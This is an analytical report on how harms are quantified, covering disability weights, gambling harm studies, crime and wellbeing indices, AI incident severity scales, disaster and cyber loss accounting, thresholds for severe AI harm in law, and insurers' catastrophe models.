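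A simpler solution is to count the full ten years for anyone whose life a measure saves, and to use disability weights only for illnesses and injuries that an event causes. Counts of harm from past events already work this way, since the life table gives a 20-year-old 69 more years whether or not she was disabled. An analyst estimating the deaths an AI safeguard would prevent should do the same.

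Anand and Hanson argue that measuring a burden and allocating resources require different information. They show that allocating resources to minimise total DALYs is unfair. A regulator could still use DALYs to estimate how much harm a fault in a model would do, and consider separately who would suffer it and whether they had any say.

### What a harm needs before it can have a weight

The survey works only for conditions that a stranger can understand from a description of about 35 words. Salomon and colleagues left conditions that were harder to explain out of the household interviews, and the hearing-loss result shows how much a missing phrase can matter. The survey is well suited to poisoning from a wrong drug dose recommended by a medical model, because most people can picture a short poisoning, which has a weight of 0.163.

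Respondents compare one individual with another, so the condition also has to be something one person can have, such as severe depression. This excludes harms such as the public losing trust in an election, which can't be described as one person's condition.

Finally, the disability weight is multiplied by how long the condition lasts. In the European survey, some respondents compared conditions that would both last a lifetime and others compared conditions that would both last a week, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.981. Researchers can therefore reasonably use the same weight for short and long illnesses. But the two conditions in each pair always lasted equally long, so the survey didn't test the formula's assumption that ten years of pain are ten times as bad as one.

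## Putting weights on harms that are not illnesses

A survey can in principle give a weight to the harm suffered by a fraud victim or a compulsive gambler, even if neither is ill, because respondents can imagine what they are going through. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly with gambling. Criminologists have instead weighted harms by prison sentences, and the British Treasury has used people's satisfaction with their lives.

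### Gambling measured like a disease

*What is the harm?* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2017) began with a survey of 3,076 gamblers and 2,129 people close to a gambler, who ticked which of 73 listed harms they had suffered. A computer program turned 798 of these answers into short first-person descriptions. A panel of 786 people, including 51 counsellors and support workers, then each judged six descriptions by two methods. They placed each description on a visual scale among nine health conditions with known weights. In a "time trade-off", they stated how much of a ten-year period they would give up to avoid the harms. Giving up four years, for example, implies a weight of 0.4.

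A standard nine-question screen had already sorted the gamblers into three groups. The average weights were 0.13 for low-risk gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.44 for problem gamblers. The weight for problem gambling was close to that for a manic episode of bipolar disorder (0.48), and the weight for low-risk gambling was close to that for moderate anxiety (0.15).

A similar study in New Zealand produced even higher weights. TDB Advisory's *Costs without benefits* (2019), a review paid for by the gaming machine industry, pointed out that these weights ranked problem gambling as worse than terminal cancer (about 0.52) and low-risk gambling as worse than an untreated leg amputation (0.164).

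This objection is weaker than it sounds. The disease weights come from asking who is healthier, while the gambling panel judged quality of life, which debt and a failing marriage also reduce. The disease weights were also the 2010 set, which gave complete deafness a lower weight than a tension headache. The two kinds of weight shouldn't be ranked together, which is a problem for the gambling study too, because it made the same comparison.

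TDB Advisory also objected that the New Zealand study counted gambling's costs but not its benefits. This objection matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to restrict gambling, but less to one that only wants to know how much harm gambling does.

A later study, *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility* (Browne, Russell and colleagues, 2022), gives a better reason to doubt the weights. It surveyed 2,603 Australian gamblers about their health, including pain, mood and energy, and compared those who had gambling problems with similar gamblers who had none.

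| Group | Australian panel | New Zealand panel | Gamblers' own health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.005 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.051 |
| Problem gamblers | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.099 |

The last column may be too low because the researchers adjusted for drinking, drug use and mental illness, some of which gambling may have caused. Without that adjustment, the loss for problem gamblers was still only 0.137, less than a third of the Australian panel's figure. The panels may have pictured a stereotypical ruined gambler. Gamblers may also have blamed gambling for troubles they would have had anyway. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2020) discuss this second possibility in *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling*.

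Many members of the Australian panel also struggled with the task. Among the experts, 92% gave reasonably consistent answers by the two methods (a correlation above 0.5), but only 45% of the other members did. Some had apparently moved the slider the wrong way. Giving inconsistent raters less influence changed the average weights by less than 0.03, so noise does not explain the gap between the panels and the gamblers.

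### Prison sentences and life satisfaction

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud proposed in 2016, weights each offence by the prison sentence that English guidelines suggest as a starting point. Murder starts at 15 years, or 5,475 days, and rape at five years, or 1,825 days. If the starting point is a fine, the weight is the number of days of work at the minimum wage needed to pay it. A city's total harm score can therefore fall even when the number of crimes rises, for example if shoplifting increases and rapes decrease.

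The index takes little work to produce, and its weights come from a public process that people can challenge. But a criminal sentence also reflects how much the offender is to blame. A careless killing carries a shorter sentence than a murder, although the victim loses just as much. A developer whose chatbot gives fatal advice may have committed no offence, which would give the death a weight of zero.

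Prison sentences also don't rise in proportion to the loss. In the 2014 fraud guideline for England and Wales, the starting point for the most culpable offenders is seven years for a fraud of £1 million and 36 weeks for one of £2,500. Four hundred frauds of £2,500 also take £1 million, but their sentences add up to about 276 years. If an AI model defrauded many people of small sums, its score would depend heavily on whether the analyst counted one offence or many.

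The British Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing uses the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from health economics. The Treasury valued a year of full health at £70,000 and assumed that it was worth seven points of life satisfaction. Seven points is the difference between a typical healthy person's score of 8 and a score of 1, which the Treasury treated as about as bad as death. The high figure comes from studies of how much extra income raises life satisfaction.

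Suppose compulsive use of a chatbot lowers the life satisfaction of 100,000 people by half a point for a year. The loss is 50,000 WELLBYs, or £650 million. A 20-year-old who dies loses 483 WELLBYs, counting seven for each year of life lost, so this loss equals about 100 such deaths.

WELLBYs can cover loneliness, debt and fear as well as illness, and they are based on the victims' own answers rather than someone else's guess. However, they don't count harms that the victim doesn't notice. A man whose insurer secretly charges him more because of a biased model may still report being satisfied.

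### How researchers grade AI harms now

AI incident databases mostly sort harms by type. The framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It also separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. CSET left severity, and how widely a harm spreads, to future versions.

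The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* builds on CSET's work and adds a severity score from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for each of ten types of harm. The scores rank incidents, but a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so adding or averaging the scores has no clear meaning.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to rank AI harms from this kind of order alone. They used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents and ranked nine groups of victims, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. A type of harm scored high if its victims were mostly in groups near the top. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85 out of 1, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

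The formula for the score, which the paper presents as an area under a curve, simplifies to

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) / number of groups

Averaging ranks treats every step between them as equal, the assumption that rank-based methods are supposed to avoid. The score also depends on who is harmed rather than how badly, so an artist's death would count for less than an inconvenience to the general public.

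Vei and colleagues call their order of groups illustrative, and it largely determines the result. Under the most favourable order, political and economic harm would score 0.13. The ranking of harms barely changed when the researchers made up to five random swaps between neighbouring groups, but people who disagree about whose suffering matters most may choose orders that differ by many more swaps than that.

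Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied a second rank-based method to 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and environmental harm ranked first. This result is the stranger of the two because, according to the tracker's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident scores above 1 for direct environmental damage.

Environmental harm ranked highest because it was almost always negligible. The method measures how far the ratings cluster at a few severity levels, and nearly all the ratings for environmental harm were 1. If every incident had the same rating, one of the paper's two main indices would be 0.462, and environmental harm scores 0.461. Malicious content, which had the highest direct severity by the researchers' earlier method, ranked last. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater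 severity, but they still suggest using the index to help set priorities. A regulator who did so might send inspectors to look for mostly negligible harms instead of more severe ones.

Vei and colleagues cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, often disagree about the severity of the same incident because the reports are incomplete. Anyone using a five-point scale should therefore have two people rate a sample of incidents independently, and should publish how often the two agree.

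Better rating would not fix gaps in the reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, compares two estimates of how self-driving car incidents developed over time, one based on the database and the other on California's mandatory reports. Agreement between them was 0.062, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

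### A procedure for AI harms

A better approach would adapt the disability-weight surveys and check the results against victims' own reports. The example of a fraud with a cloned voice is invented.

The researchers start by interviewing victims and writing short descriptions of mild, typical and severe cases. They don't mention AI, since that could skew the answers. The description of a typical case might read, "This person has lost $8,000 in savings, sleeps badly, feels ashamed and dreads answering the phone." Follow-up interviews show that this condition lasts six months on average.

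Respondents then compare pairs of people and say who is worse off, because asking who is healthier would miss the lost savings. As anchors, some pairs include health states with published weights, such as mild anxiety (0.030), moderate anxiety (0.133) and moderate depression (0.396). Repeating a few pairs shows which respondents are answering at random.

Suppose 84% of respondents think the fraud victim is worse off than the person with mild anxiety, and 69% think the person with moderate anxiety is worse off than the victim. In the model behind the disability weights, these shares correspond to distances of 1 and 0.5, so the victim is two-thirds of the way from mild to moderate anxiety. Converting that position with the same logit scale gives a weight of about 0.083. If the fraud has 10,000 victims, the total is

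10,000 × 0.5 years × 0.083 ≈ 410 DALYs

or about as much as six deaths at age 20.

This calculation uses weights that came from a question about health. The researchers should check that the anchors keep roughly the same order and spacing when respondents are asked who is worse off. They should also ask some respondents how many such frauds a programme would have to prevent to do as much good as preventing one death. Otherwise the comparison with deaths depends on a link that is weak even for diseases.

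The researchers should next check whether groups disagree, because losing $8,000 is an annoyance to some people and a disaster to others. If the weight is 0.20 among the poorest respondents and 0.04 among the richest, the average describes neither group well, and the researchers should publish both weights. They should also compare victims with non-victims, and one country with another.

Finally, the researchers compare the health and life satisfaction of real victims with those of similar people who escaped the fraud. If the gap were the same as for problem gamblers, the total would fall from 410 DALYs to about 90. An analyst should then use the whole range, from about 90 to 410 DALYs, and rank the fraud above another risk only if that ranking holds at both ends.

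### Elections, rights and double counting

Some harms have no individual victim to describe. Suppose forged videos change the result of a national election. The damage is that the country has a government its voters did not choose. Surveying voters and adding up their distress would not measure this, because the losing side is also upset after an honest election, and the winning side is pleased if nobody discovers the forgery. At best, an analyst can report the harm separately, with facts such as the number of votes affected and whether anyone can correct the result.

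Rights raise a different problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many people refuse to trade certain values, such as human life or justice, for money, and are outraged at being asked to. They might still agree that a wrongly imprisoned man is worse off than a man with back pain, but that doesn't mean curing enough back pain would justify imprisoning him. Weights can help show how badly a violation hurts the victim, while laws and company rules set what is forbidden however the weighted harms add up.

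Double counting is easier to fix. The fraud victim's distress comes partly from losing the money, so adding $8,000 to a money value for the 0.083 weight counts some of the harm twice. The researchers can test a second description, in which the bank refunds the money after a week. If that description gets a weight of 0.03, this is the harm that remains without the financial loss. An analyst can then add the money value of the lower weight to the $8,000, or use the full weight and leave out the $8,000.

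### When a billion small harms outweigh thousands of deaths

A harm with a small weight can make up much of a total if it affects enough people. In Victoria, Australia, low-risk gamblers account for 50% of the harm from gambling and problem gamblers for only 15%, according to the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation's *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria*. Each low-risk gambler has a small weight, but there are far more of them. *A population-level metric for gambling-related harm* (Browne, Greer and colleagues, 2017) puts the state's total at 101,675 years of life lost.

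That total depends heavily on the panel's weights. Replacing them with the losses from gamblers' own health reports would cut the total to about a ninth and reduce the low-risk share from 50% to about 17%. The researchers could not distinguish the loss behind that 17% from zero.

AI products can have many more users than Victoria has gamblers. Suppose a chatbot slightly worsens the lives of a billion people, and this harm has a weight of 0.0005, a sixth of the weight for slightly impaired distance vision. The total is 500,000 DALYs a year, as many as from the deaths of about 7,200 people aged 20. No existing survey can measure a weight this small, since the uncertainty interval for slightly impaired vision is 12 times as wide as the chatbot's weight.

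Even if the weight were certain, many people would deny that slight annoyances could add up to thousands of deaths. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think one early death is worse than 5 million moderate headaches. But they see nothing wrong with driving to a shop for headache pills, even if the trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. If 5 million people make that trip, about five of them will die. Norcross concludes that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

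Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat a familiar risk such as driving as zero and overestimate an unfamiliar one such as poison gas. That may explain the reactions, but it doesn't show which one a regulator should follow, since ignoring a real risk is a mistake. A better reply to Norcross is that each driver accepts the risk to cure their own headache, which is different from letting one person die so that millions of others avoid a headache.

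One remedy is a minimum weight, below which a harm counts as zero. In the gambling debate, Delfabbro and King argued for such a "meaningful threshold". In *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) add that some supposed harms may be ordinary choices about time and money. For example, one screen counts reduced savings as a harm, though someone who spends $20 on a lottery ticket instead of saving it may simply enjoy lotteries. The dispute continues, although Browne (2025) describes that screen as the most widely adopted measure of gambling harm.

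Browne and Rockloff (2017) reply in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling* that a threshold is arbitrary and unnecessary because raters can already give a trivial harm a weight of zero. This is true in principle, but many people misunderstood the slider, which makes it a poor way to distinguish zero from 0.0005.

Their worry about arbitrariness is more serious. With a minimum of 0.001, a harm of 0.0009 to each of a billion people would count for nothing, while a harm of 0.0011 to each would count for 1.1 million DALYs. A company could also split one harm into several that each fall below the minimum. A regulator can prevent this by applying the minimum to the total harm a product does to each person over a year.

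The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes a more principled threshold, on which a smaller harm can count against a larger one only if a person could reasonably choose to avoid suffering the smaller harm rather than save a stranger from the larger one. Nobody could reasonably let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death, but someone might reasonably refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, so enough lost legs could outweigh a death. Headaches still count in full against other headaches, which a fixed minimum weight would not allow.

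Another option is to count the people affected by deaths, serious harms and minor harms separately. If one product is worse in every category, nobody has to weigh headaches against deaths. If each product is worse in some categories, a manager with one tester to assign still has to choose, but can at least see when the case for testing a product rests entirely on harms too small to measure.

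## Direct, indirect, insured and economic loss

Many harms can be measured without a survey, because the victims lose money and can say how much. But analysts studying the same event may publish totals that differ by a factor of five or ten, because they count different losses.

Suppose a fire destroys a factory. Replacing the building, machines and stock costs $50 million, which is the direct loss. The factory stays shut for nine months and loses $15 million of income. Its suppliers and customers lose another $10 million because they can't sell to it or buy from it, although their own buildings are untouched. Together, these lost earnings make up an indirect loss of $25 million. The owner's insurers pay $35 million for the property and $8 million for the lost income, so the insured loss is $43 million.

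| What the analyst counts | Loss from the fire |
|---|---|
| Direct loss | $50 million |
| Indirect loss | $25 million |
| Insured loss | $43 million |
| Economic loss, factory only | $65 million |
| Economic loss, with suppliers and customers | $75 million |

The insured loss is part of the other losses, so nobody should add it to them.

### Counting the same income twice

A machine is worth the income its owner expects from it, converted into today's money. Adding the value of a destroyed machine to all the income it would have earned therefore counts the same loss twice, as Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb (2016) explain in the World Bank paper *Are Losses from Natural Disasters More Than Just Asset Losses?*

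The factory's $15 million is easier to defend, because it covers only the months before the new machines start work, but it can still overlap with the replacement cost. Suppose a machine costs $50 million, never wears out and earns $2.5 million a year, and the interest rate is 5%. If the owner replaces it a year after the fire, the $50 million payment is worth $47.6 million at the time of the fire, and the lost year of income is worth $2.4 million. The total is $50 million, the price of the machine. An owner who claims $52.5 million leaves out the $2.5 million of interest earned by keeping the $50 million in the bank for that year.

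If the machine earned $7.5 million a year, the same calculation would give a loss of $54.8 million, about 10% more than the machine's price. With a ten-year wait, the loss would be $88.6 million. The true loss exceeds the replacement cost when the asset earned more than the interest on its price.

Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb argue that this is the usual case after a disaster. A flood destroys busy roads as well as quiet ones, and nobody can move a quiet road to replace a busy one. Under standard assumptions, they find that output losses are about three times those in a conventional economic model. They estimate that lost consumption exceeds asset losses by 10% if rebuilding takes one year. If it takes ten years, the excess is 80% in their abstract and 50% in their introduction, but by either figure it grows when rebuilding is slower.

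Income that people lose because of damage to someone else's property is a separate loss, and it can be large. During the 2011 floods in Thailand, Toyota lost more production than any other carmaker, even though none of its plants flooded, because the water reached a critical supplier. World production of hard disk drives fell by 30% over six months. Figures from PreventionWeb for the 2010 Haiti earthquake imply that indirect losses made up about 41% of the total. If an AI model that thousands of companies depend on failed, it could harm them as the flooded supplier harmed Toyota, even if the developer's own losses were small.

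### What the disaster databases count

The best-known yearly totals come from two reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Swiss Re's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) gives economic losses of $220 billion, of which $107 billion were insured. Adding man-made disasters, such as explosions and shipwrecks, raises the totals to $235 billion and $120 billion. Munich Re's figures for natural disasters are almost the same, at $224 billion and about $108 billion, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Natural disaster figures for 2025* (2026).

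Swiss Re's definition of economic loss includes damage and the income that the damaged business loses as a result. It excludes suppliers' lost earnings and any fall in national output, so the invented fire would count as $65 million. (Swiss Re would not actually record the fire, since a disaster with few casualties needs an economic loss of at least $136.3 million or, for most types, an insured loss of at least $68.1 million.) Swiss Re's figures for insured losses also exclude life insurance and liability claims, and it admits that this tends to understate the cost of man-made disasters. Leaving out liability claims could be a serious problem for AI, because many victims would seek compensation from the developer or the company that used the model.

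EM-DAT, a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, gives a lower total of $169.7 billion for 2025. It includes a disaster if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Its definition of damage is unclear. Our World in Data's *Global damage costs from natural disasters* (2025) describes EM-DAT's figure both as damage to property, crops and livestock and as all losses "directly or indirectly due to the disaster". EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) notes that the $15.6 billion figure for floods in Thailand includes indirect effects on national output and may be revised down.

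These databases are not fully independent. EM-DAT's *Economic Impact Variables* explains that when a reinsurer supplies the figure for insured damage, EM-DAT generally takes the figure for total damage from the same source. EM-DAT and Munich Re both put losses from the January 2025 Los Angeles fires at $53 billion, so the two figures may come from a single estimate.

The United Nations commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, ECLAC, accounts separately for two kinds of disaster effects. In its handbook, republished by UN Women (2021), "damage" means destroyed assets, while "losses" and "additional costs" mean disrupted flows of income and spending. Governments can use the first account to plan rebuilding and the second to help people back to work. ECLAC's studies of disasters between 1972 and 2011 total about $150 billion of damage and $63 billion of losses, at 2000 prices. The split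 between damage and losses varies by disaster. Earthquakes mostly destroy homes and public buildings, while El Niño in Peru caused the highest losses of any disaster studied, about $7.6 billion.

Even the value of a destroyed asset depends on how it is calculated. The handbook uses the price of an equivalent replacement, but ECLAC's *Disaster Assessment Training Manual* deducts wear and tear so that nobody gains from a disaster. If age had reduced the value of the factory's property by 40%, the direct loss would be $30 million under the manual's rule instead of $50 million under the handbook's.

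*From billions to trillions* (2025), by the UN's disaster office (UNDRR), gives the widest count. It puts direct disaster costs at about $202 billion a year and the total, including knock-on costs and damage to ecosystems, at more than $2.3 trillion.

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, insured | Property and interruption claims, without liability or life insurance | $107 billion in 2025 |
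| EM-DAT | Reported damage, sometimes with indirect effects | $169.7 billion in 2025 |
| UNDRR, direct | Direct costs | About $202 billion a year |
| Swiss Re, economic | Damage and the interruption it causes at the same business | $220 billion in 2025 |
| UNDRR, total | Direct, knock-on and ecosystem costs | More than $2.3 trillion a year |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. The wide estimate includes real harms, but most of it depends on estimates of knock-on effects and on prices assigned to things that nobody sells. Comparing a wide estimate for AI with a narrow one for storms makes AI look worse than it is.

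The choice of measure can also change which of two disasters looks worse. PropertyCasualty360's *Insured global disaster losses hit $108B in 2025* (2026) reports insured losses of $40 billion from the Los Angeles fires and $1.5 billion from a March 2025 earthquake centred in Myanmar. The fires' insured losses were about 27 times the earthquake's, but their overall losses, $53 billion against $12 billion, were only about four times as large. Carbon Brief's *How wildfires and storms drove insurance losses in 2025 in three charts* cites a far broader estimate for the fires of $250 billion to $275 billion. Yet the earthquake killed far more people, at least 3,820 in Myanmar alone, compared with about 30 in the fires.

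Insured loss depends heavily on who can afford insurance. Swiss Re's figures for 2025 imply that insurance covered 72% of disaster losses in North America but only 13% in Asia. An AI company that used insured loss to rank risks would give most weight to harms in rich countries.

### When a dollar matters more to the poor

Even a complete total treats $1,000 lost by a millionaire as equal to $1,000 lost by a farm worker. World Bank economists correct for this by estimating wellbeing loss. They first work out how far the destruction of assets reduces what each household can consume, and then give more weight to poorer households. For small losses, a common formula is

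wellbeing loss = Σ (lost consumption × weight), with weight = (average consumption / household's consumption)^η

The exponent η sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At η = 0, every dollar lost counts the same. If a household consumes a quarter of the average, its losses are multiplied by 4 at η = 1 and by 8 at η = 1.5. The weighted total is in dollars lost by a household with average consumption.

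The World Bank estimated that natural disasters cost $520 billion a year worldwide, 60% more than asset losses, according to BloombergNEF's *Natural disasters cost $520 billion a year, World Bank says*. *Measuring natural risks in the Philippines* estimates average annual losses of $1.4 billion in assets and $3.9 billion in wellbeing. The poorest fifth of Filipinos suffer 9% of the asset losses but 31% of the wellbeing losses. Each dollar of assets they lose therefore counts as about $9.60 of wellbeing loss, compared with $2.10 for everyone else.

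These weights change priorities, because a dike that protects a poor district may prevent more wellbeing loss than one that protects a rich district, even though it saves less property. The same applies to protection against fraud. If an AI model takes $1,500 from each of a million people who consume a quarter of the average, they lose $1.5 billion, but the wellbeing loss at η = 1 is about $6 billion. The choice of η is a judgement, like a disability weight, so an analyst should publish the unweighted total beside the weighted one.

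### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover

A software failure may cost billions without physically damaging anything. ITU's *U4SSC KPIs Verification Manual*, a UN guide for cities, defines direct loss as the value of destroyed physical assets, so a computer that crashes and restarts adds almost nothing to it. Most of the cost of such a failure is lost sales and idle staff.

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine through the networks of international companies and made their files unrecoverable. An early total from the security firm Cybereason, reported by the Council on Foreign Relations, was $1.2 billion, but it covered only companies that had disclosed losses. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* gives the US government's estimate as $10 billion. It also puts the losses from each of two email worms, from 2003 and 2004, at more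 than $65 billion, which would make NotPetya a below-average cyber catastrophe. That ranking is meaningful only if all the estimates cover the same kinds of loss.

Insured losses from NotPetya were also hard to estimate. Reuters' *Merck's Cyber Attack Could Cost Insurers $275M* reported the first estimate of what insurers would pay the drug company Merck, made by Property Claim Services (PCS), which collects data on insurers' losses. PCS later put Merck's insured loss at $2 billion, out of $3 billion for all companies, according to Reinsurance News. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion in court, so the later figure may have been too high. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* gives a final total of just under $3.3 billion for all companies, about 90% of it under policies that insurers had not written with cyberattacks in mind.

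Two other victims, the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, had large losses and no cyber insurance, according to Verisk's *PCS global risk loss report 2017*. FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million, but Verisk's *PCS cyber catastrophe NotPetya's tail* puts the loss at about $1 billion.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved, and many machines worked again once staff deleted a file. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that. Parametrix's chief executive put worldwide losses at around $15 billion, with $1.5 billion to $3 billion insured. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated insured losses of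 $400 million to $1.5 billion under policies written specifically for cyber risks. Parametrix called its $5.4 billion a "direct" loss, although hardly any of it would be direct loss under the UN guide.

A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped its production for about five weeks from the start of September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation that grades cyberattacks, put the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The estimate covers more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers, and JLR bore more than half of the cost. JLR's accounts for that quarter show £196 million in exceptional costs from the attack, about a tenth of the Centre's figure. The £196 million excludes lost sales, which appear elsewhere in the accounts. The trade publication The Insurer reported that JLR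 had not finalised any cyber insurance before the attack.

| Event | Estimates of total loss | Estimates of insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $1.2 billion (disclosed losses) to $10 billion (all losses) | $3 billion to $3.3 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion (500 US companies) to $15 billion (worldwide) | $0.4 billion to $3 billion |
| JLR, 2025 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (United Kingdom), or roughly $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion | Apparently little or none |

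The range for JLR is narrow because it comes from one organisation using one definition, not because the loss was easier to measure. Estimates of lost production also depend on how much of it a company makes up later. Multiplying the weeks of closure by normal weekly output overstates the damage, because it counts a car that JLR builds in February instead of September as lost.

Insurance covered about a third of NotPetya's estimated cost, perhaps a fifth or less of CrowdStrike's and hardly any of JLR's. These are only three events, but they give little reason to expect insurers' records to capture most of the cost of an AI failure.

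### Theft, lost customers and share prices

Some reported losses are transfers, in which one person's loss is another's gain. Delta Air Lines told investors that the CrowdStrike failure had cut its revenue by about $380 million and added $170 million of costs, while cancelled flights had saved it $50 million in fuel. The net cost to Delta was about $500 million. But some of its passengers bought tickets from other airlines, so the cost to the country was probably lower. Insurance payments are also transfers, because they move a loss from the victim to the insurer without reducing it.

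Theft is hard to classify because it transfers wealth without destroying it. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. A strict economist would count only the resulting costs, such as the investigation and new security. But few people would accept a total in which the thieves' gain cancels the victims' loss, and a count of harm has no reason to include that gain. The best solution is to report stolen money on its own line, so that readers can include it when they ask how much victims lost and leave it out when they ask how much poorer the world became.

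Falls in share prices are easier to exclude. CrowdStrike's shares lost roughly $25 billion of market value in the two weeks after the failure, far more than Parametrix's worldwide estimate of the damage. Part of the fall came from investors expecting lawsuits, which would move some of the customers' losses to CrowdStrike, so adding that part to the customers' losses would count some of them twice. Another part came from investors expecting customers to move to rival companies, which is a transfer. The rest may have been temporary pessimism, and the shares had recovered by early 2025.

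### Which events pass $1 billion

Laws and company rules on severe AI harm use different terms for financial loss, and the choice of term can determine whether an event counts. If an AI agent had deliberately sent out CrowdStrike's update as an attack, with the same results, the event might count under some of these terms but not others.

| Wording | What would count | Amount | More than $1 billion? |
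|---|---|---|---|
| "Damage to, or loss of, property" (California, and New York as amended) | Broken equipment and destroyed data | Close to zero | Probably not |
| "Damages" (New York's original text) | Probably lost income and repair costs, if a court would award them | Up to $15 billion | Probably |
| "Economic damage" (OpenAI) | Lost income and repair costs | $5.4 billion to $15 billion | Yes, but OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions |

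The same event could therefore count as a catastrophe under New York's original wording but not under its present one. A lawyer could argue that a computer that won't start is damaged property, but most of the $5.4 billion would still be lost income.

An attack like NotPetya, which destroyed data, would be more likely to meet the property test. California's law defines property as tangible or intangible, which should include data. But someone would still have to put a value on the files, and the $10 billion estimate does not separate their value from lost sales. Theft fits the wording more easily. If an AI agent had robbed Bybit, the $1.5 billion would almost certainly count as a "loss of property", although the world as a whole lost far less from the theft than from the CrowdStrike failure.

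Lawmakers may have good reasons to prefer property damage as a measure, since it is easier to prove than lost income and harder to inflate. But AI failures in software will mostly cause lost income. A threshold for these failures should explicitly include income lost through interruption, and specify whether losses to suppliers and customers count and how stolen money is treated. It should also exclude changes in share prices, as New York's law does.

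The text should also set a date for the estimate. FedEx's reported loss from NotPetya more than tripled after its first disclosure, and the forecast loss for Merck's insurers rose sevenfold. A developer required to report any incident costing more than $1 billion could honestly decide in the first week that it had nothing to report. The duty should therefore cover losses that can reasonably be forecast as well as those victims have already confirmed.

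## How insurers estimate catastrophe losses, and what they do about AI

Insurers price cover for disasters such as hurricanes using catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of disasters and calculate the claims from each disaster. They can't just average past claims, because most years bring no severe hurricane and one bad year can cost more than the previous twenty. For AI, insurers have even fewer past claims and, so far, no comparable model.

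### From a simulated storm to a claim

*From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (Gao, 2026) describes a catastrophe model as three linked modules. The hazard module holds a catalogue of tens of thousands of plausible simulated events, which modellers create by varying a few hundred historical records. The vulnerability module estimates the damage to each building from the wind speed or water depth there, and the financial module applies the terms of each insurance policy. A major model can take more than two years and tens of millions of dollars to build.

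Suppose a simulated hurricane reaches a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild, and houses of its type lose 20% of their value at the storm's wind speed. The damage is $80,000. The owner pays the first $10,000, so the claim is $70,000. If a stronger storm destroys the house, the damage is $400,000, but the policy pays at most $300,000 and the owner bears the other $100,000. The model repeats this for every insured building and adds up the claims.

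Rebuilding also costs more after a large disaster, because many owners need builders at once. Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, estimates in its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) that this effect adds 10% to average yearly claims worldwide. It could add 23% to costs in the United States after a 1-in-100-year hurricane.

### Average annual loss and the exceedance probability curve

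Verisk's catalogue covers 100,000 simulated years, but ten invented years are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Year | Claims from each event ($ million) | Year's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 and 30 | 40 |
| 4 | None | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | None | 0 |
| 8 | 60 and 40 | 100 |
| 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | None | 0 |

The claims add up to $500 million, so the average annual loss is $50 million. Only two of the ten years cost more than that. The insurer draws the exceedance probability curve by counting how many years reach each total.

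| Total for the year | Years that reach it | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 6 | 60% |
| $20 million or more | 5 | 50% |
| $30 million or more | 4 | 40% |
| $40 million or more | 3 | 30% |
| $100 million or more | 2 | 20% |
| $300 million or more | 1 | 10% |

This is the arithmetic of an F-N curve with dollars in place of deaths. The average annual loss corresponds to expected deaths, and it equals the area under the curve in the same way:

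(10 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.3) + (60 × 0.2) + (200 × 0.1) = 50

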